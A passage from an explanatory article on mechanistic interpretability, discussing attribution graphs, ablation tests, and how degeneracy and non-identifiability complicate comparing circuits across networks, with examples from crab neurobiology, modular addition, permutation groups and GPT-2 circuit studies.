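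Error nodes have a similar limitation. They show how much the transcoder's mistakes contribute to later features, but not what caused the missing part of the MLP's output, so an important computation there would appear in the graph only through its effects. Because the graph includes only active features, it also leaves out any that other features have suppressed to zero. The answer may depend on those features being inactive, just as choosing one name depends on ruling out the other.

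Even with these omissions, the graphs are too large to read easily. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that the graph for a short factual prompt in a small Gemma model typically has 600 to 5,000 features, and that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret one graph. Researchers therefore group features under labels such as "Texas" or "say Austin".

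Grouping loses more information. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's software placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, and 53% of the input's influence on the output passed through them. An earlier version made by hand used 21 features in five groups and accounted for 30%. A diagram with five labelled boxes can look like a complete explanation even though most of the influence bypasses the boxes.

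### Checking the graph by changing the model

Researchers can test the graph's predictions by ablation. In the invented example, removing the Texas feature should lower the input to the "Austin" feature from 3.5 to 1.5. If the real change is much smaller or larger, something held fixed in the graph has probably changed, such as the attention patterns or a feature that was previously off.

These tests are more convincing when run on the original model than on the replacement model. Yang and colleagues changed features in the replacement model and judged the effects by inspecting its answers. This shows that the features control the replacement, but it's only indirect evidence about the original, whose MLPs may do things that the transcoders don't capture.

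Birardi and Paulo let attention change during their tests. They suppressed the features labelled for one answer, such as those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and amplified the features for another. They then checked whether the model switched to the new answer. For comparison, they repeated the swaps with the same number of random features from the same layers.

| Question | Swaps tested | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
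|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels clearly identify features that matter, and not merely because those features are influential. In a separate test with Austin as the target, the labelled groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states, while the most influential features, chosen regardless of label, succeeded for at most 6.

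These success rates are higher than a single attempt would give. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features and, where the default failed, a range of amplification strengths, then counted the best result. They ran a similar search with the random features, so the comparison is fair.

Some of the combinations also include the features that promote the answer. Amplifying "say Austin" until the model answers "Austin" doesn't test whether it normally reaches that answer through Texas. Swapping only the state features is a better test of that step, because the model still has to work out the capital from the state.

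## Different wiring with the same function

People also reason in the opposite direction, from different wiring to different computation, as Kong and colleagues did with their retrained models. This inference fails if more than one wiring can do the same job. There is good evidence that this is the case in crabs and lobsters. The evidence from AI models is harder to interpret, and researchers have since reinterpreted some of the best-known examples.

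### Degeneracy, redundancy and non-identifiability

A system is degenerate if different structures can produce the same function. The genetic code is a simple example, because several three-letter codes can specify the same amino acid.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found redundancy in GPT-2 Small. Its backup name-mover heads do little in normal use but take over when researchers ablate the main ones.

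Even when researchers know a structure completely, the evidence may fit several explanations equally well. This limit is called non-identifiability. Suppose a neuron's output is 0 when both of its inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if we count any output above 0.25 as "on" and AND if we count only outputs above 0.75, and nothing about the neuron itself determines which cutoff to use.

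"The same function" can mean the same answers or the same method. Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, or carry out the same method on different wiring. A researcher who asks whether two models compute alike usually cares whether their methods match, which is harder to establish than whether their answers do.

### Many settings for one rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters produces a rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled this circuit with one cell for each group. They used five or six versions of each cell, with different membrane currents, and five or six strengths for each of the seven synapses. They simulated all of the roughly 20 million combinations.

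About 450,000 of the networks, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real lobsters. Some of these had very different settings but nearly identical output. A synapse could be strong in one network and weak in another if other settings compensated. The settings still matter, because the other 98% of combinations did not produce a rhythm within that range.

Averaging the settings of several working models can produce one that doesn't work. Golowasch and colleagues showed this in 2002 using models of single neurons that all fired in the same way. A model with their average settings fired differently.

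Real animals also vary. Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009) measured two synapses, a membrane current and the expression of six ion-channel genes in individual crabs. All of these differed considerably between animals whose ganglia produced the same kind of rhythm. Many of the measurements were correlated, as one would expect if some properties compensate for others.

Heat exposes some of these differences. In studies published in 2010 and 2012, Tang and colleagues warmed crab ganglia. As the temperature rose from 7 to 23°C, the rhythm sped up, but the neurons kept nearly the same relative timing. Above 23°C, the timing varied much more between animals, and some rhythms broke down and recovered only when the ganglion cooled.

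These studies are mostly about the strengths of connections and the properties of cells, not about which neurons connect. They show that two animals can produce the same rhythm even if the strength of a connection differs severalfold between them, but not that very different sets of connections would work equally well.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-known AI example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer does it. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued that similar networks use a different method.

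Both methods place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The "clock" method adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, because

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B.$$

Attention can do the multiplication. The "pizza" method avoids multiplication by taking the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line, or pizza slice, the midpoint is on. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer.

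| Sum | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 | 1 |
| 6 + 7 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 | 1 |
| 4 + 10 | 120° and 300° | none | 0 | unclear (should be 2) |
| 1 + 7 | 30° and 210° | none | 0 | unclear (should be 8) |

The last two rows show the method's weakness. When two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to every slice.

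The two methods therefore predict different scores for a candidate answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. With the pizza method, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. They measured how little the score depended on that distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary transformer scored 0.85 and the fixed one 0.17. The methods also differ in how the score responds to small changes in each input, and this test separated the two networks as well.

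Later work has cast doubt on this account. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that both kinds of network use the same, more general method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups with different spacings together leave only one candidate. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

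Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two original networks and found the pizza-like disc of midpoints in both, including the supposed clock. They then studied 703 trained networks of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs excited each neuron most. The results for ordinary and fixed attention differed only slightly, though the difference was statistically significant. A network that received the two inputs side by side, rather than added together, formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead. But the disc is a flattened version of that surface, so they argue that all four designs use the same family of representations.

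The two networks did differ on Zhong and colleagues' tests, so the dispute is partly about how much networks must differ to count as using different algorithms. But the clock and the pizza are no longer a safe example of two unrelated solutions to the same task.

### How networks combine shuffles

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, or ways of shuffling objects. Given two shuffles of five cards, the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible answers.

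Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with every candidate $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big).$$

The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Each group of shuffles has several suitable kinds of matrix, and networks trained from different random seeds learned different selections of them. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for "weak" universality, in which networks share general principles but the specific circuits they learn are somewhat arbitrary.

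Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron helps to determine whether, for example, card 1 ends up in position 5. Suppose the first shuffle sends card 1 to position $k$. The card ends up in position 5 only if the second shuffle moves the card in position $k$ to position 5. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on where it sends card 1. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which position it moves to position 5. The two numbers cancel only if the positions match. Twenty-five such tests are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards.

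Most of the original evidence fitted both accounts, so Stander and colleagues looked for a test that would distinguish them. The networks' neurons replace negative sums with zero, which loses information if the important distinction is between zero and everything else. They therefore replaced this step with the absolute value, which is zero only when the sum is zero. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average error fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. The matrix account doesn't predict that improvement. Stander and colleagues also found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

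Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both earlier accounts had missed much of the networks' internal structure, and offered an explanation that combines them. They used it to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. This worked for a large share of the networks, and many of the others did not fit the explanation. Theorists are still studying the task. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks that see every pair of inputs during training.

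Two teams explained the same kind of network differently because the evidence allowed both explanations, so their dispute is mainly a case of non-identifiability. The variation Chughtai and colleagues found between seeds is closer to degeneracy.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many explanations can fit one network, using networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

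The researchers first ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, as with the neuron that could be OR or AND, that were consistent from layer to layer. The perfect circuits had an average of 536 such readings each, which gave more than 45,000 explanations for one tiny network.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched a network for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

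As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further. Real models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations than a network of the same size that learns one.

Some of these explanations are probably trivial variants, since adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. They also question whether an explanation always needs to be unique. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a model, but uniqueness matters much more for deciding whether two models use the same method.

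### Two circuits that share 96 edges

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but researchers can look for counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) extracted a circuit for the Mary-and-John task from GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They ran each circuit with every other edge set to zero.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Each chose the right name every time. Results were similar on eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5% and 11%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single circuit. They distinguish such alternative circuits from backup heads, which become important only after damage.

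The two circuits still shared 96 edges, despite the penalty. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges in this kind of graph, so two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing would give, even though more than 1,190 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either the shared edges matter much more than the rest, or the other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

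The circuits found in 20 repeated searches also seem to share a core. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, but random circuits of this size would have none in common. Those 11 edges alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, and just three of them gave it 86.7% of the time. When Chen and colleagues banned those three edges, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task. They could still find good circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately, so the three edges aren't essential to either pattern.

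A circuit that performs a task on its own may use a different method from the full model. One such circuit has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 of layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified that head as a negative mover, which lowers the scores of names. With all its other inputs set to zero, the head has no basis for favoring any token, so it should attend to all of them equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would probably lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. This method relies on counting names, unlike the one researchers have described in the full model.

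Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits with the same function. Their proof assumes that the effects of edges approximately add up. If each edge contributes a little towards the right answer, any subset of edges whose total effect is large enough gives that answer. Just forty edges have about a trillion subsets, and many of these have nearly the same total effect.

If this is right, two circuits with low overlap may be two samples from one computation spread over many edges, rather than two mechanisms. Either way, two good circuits from the same model can overlap by as little as 4%, so low overlap between two models' circuits is weak evidence that the models work differently. The search that found this penalised overlap, which most researchers don't do, so the comparison with ordinary studies isn't exact.

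### Circuits that mix several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to find one circuit where there are several mechanisms. Most extraction methods average each edge's score over a set of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests what happens when the prompts need different mechanisms, by mixing two tasks in equal parts. In one task, a Llama model adds numbers. In the other, it reads which object is in which box and names the contents of one box.

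| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A score of 1 means the circuit preserves the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, so its score didn't show that it combined two mechanisms. Almost all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits.

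A model can also use different circuits for variants of the same task, which would explain why circuits often fail to transfer between them. Among 136 pairs of variants compared, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In a Qwen model, the circuit for naming the first object in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 on the question about the eighth.

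One-way transfer doesn't prove there are two mechanisms, since one may contain the other. But a comparison between models should probably start by grouping prompts that rely on similar edges, as the researchers propose. Otherwise, two models could appear to differ only because their circuits blend the same mechanisms in different proportions.

### Comparing two models without explaining either

If one algorithm can have many circuits, comparing two individual circuits may be the wrong test. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare families of circuits instead. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can test for this "interpretive equivalence" without working out what either algorithm is.

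1. In each model, find components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Make variants of each model by altering those components. The variants should still use the original algorithm.
3. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their internal representations.
4. Check whether a variant of model 1 is closer to another variant of model 1 than to a variant of model 2. Do the same starting from model 2. The distance depends on how well a linear formula can predict one set of representations from the other, in both directions.
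5. Repeat this $n$ times. If $s$ is the number of comparisons in which the variant from the same model was closer, the score is $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

Suppose there are 100 rounds of two comparisons each. If we can't tell the models apart by their representations, the variant from the same model should be closer about half the time, so $s$ is about 100 and the score is about 1. If that variant is closer in 190 of the 200 comparisons, the score is 0.1.

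To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers with different sizes and weights. Pairs of transformers that implemented the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting program and one counting program averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected both the exact program and the broader kind of method.

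Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task, using ten variants of each model. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. They think this agrees with earlier studies of the circuits. If they are right, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times larger.

### What the equivalence test assumes

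The calibration is convincing because the right answers were known. The GPT-2 and Pythia result is harder to interpret because shared training text and design could make representations within a family similar for reasons unrelated to this task, and the circuits don't divide neatly by family. A useful control would be a task that both families solve the same way. If the score between families were still low, it would be measuring family resemblance.

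Another result from Sun and Toneva suggests caution in interpreting the size of the scores. They compared two very different tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token in ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. The two tasks scored 0.48, slightly higher than two different sorting programs did. A middling score may therefore partly reflect representations that a single model uses for everything.

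How the variants are made also matters. In the calibration, they were transformers built to follow a known program. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they were altered copies of one trained model, and these copies may cover only a small part of the possible implementations. The method also assumes that the altered components are irrelevant, but if a model has several circuits for a task, some of those components may belong to another circuit.

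Sun and Toneva prove a bound that shows where the test is weakest. Leaving out several error terms, it is

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}},$$

where $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two explanations and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the models' representations. Each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same explanation. If very different networks can implement one algorithm, $\kappa$ is large, and similar representations guarantee little. That is the situation in a highly degenerate system.

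### What perturbation can settle

Comparing structures can't show which differences matter. It can even fail to distinguish between tasks. In some Gemma models, Li and Subramani found identical circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for Boolean logic and the Mary-and-John task. Perturbing a network can help decide between explanations that fit its structure equally well, if they predict different results.

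Ablation can reveal redundancy. If a head becomes active only after the main head is removed, it is a backup. If two routes are both active in the intact model, removing either one should change how highly the model scores the right answer relative to other answers, even if its final answer stays the same.

A milder perturbation can expose differences between two networks that behave alike, as heat does in crabs. Both of Zhong and colleagues' networks represented numbers on several circles, each with a different spacing. When the researchers kept only three circles, the ordinary transformer still got every sum right, while the one with fixed attention got 91.4%. With a single circle, the fixed-attention network fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two inputs were certain distances apart. The ordinary transformer's accuracy didn't depend on that distance. So the networks have different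 weaknesses, even if they use the same general method.

Researchers could do the same with two language models whose circuits for a task barely overlap. They could add increasing amounts of noise to each model's representations and record which prompts each model fails on first. If the models fail on the same kinds of prompt in the same order, they probably depend on the same information despite their different circuits. If one fails when the names are far apart and the other when a name is rare, their methods probably differ, even though they give the same answers without noise.

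Perturbation tests also have limits. All 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found in the XOR network passed one perfectly, because the rival algorithms predicted the same results. Severe perturbations can also create behaviour that the intact model never shows, as probably happened with the three-edge circuit. The most informative experiments are like Stander and colleagues' change to the neurons, where one explanation predicted an improvement and the other gave no reason to expect one.
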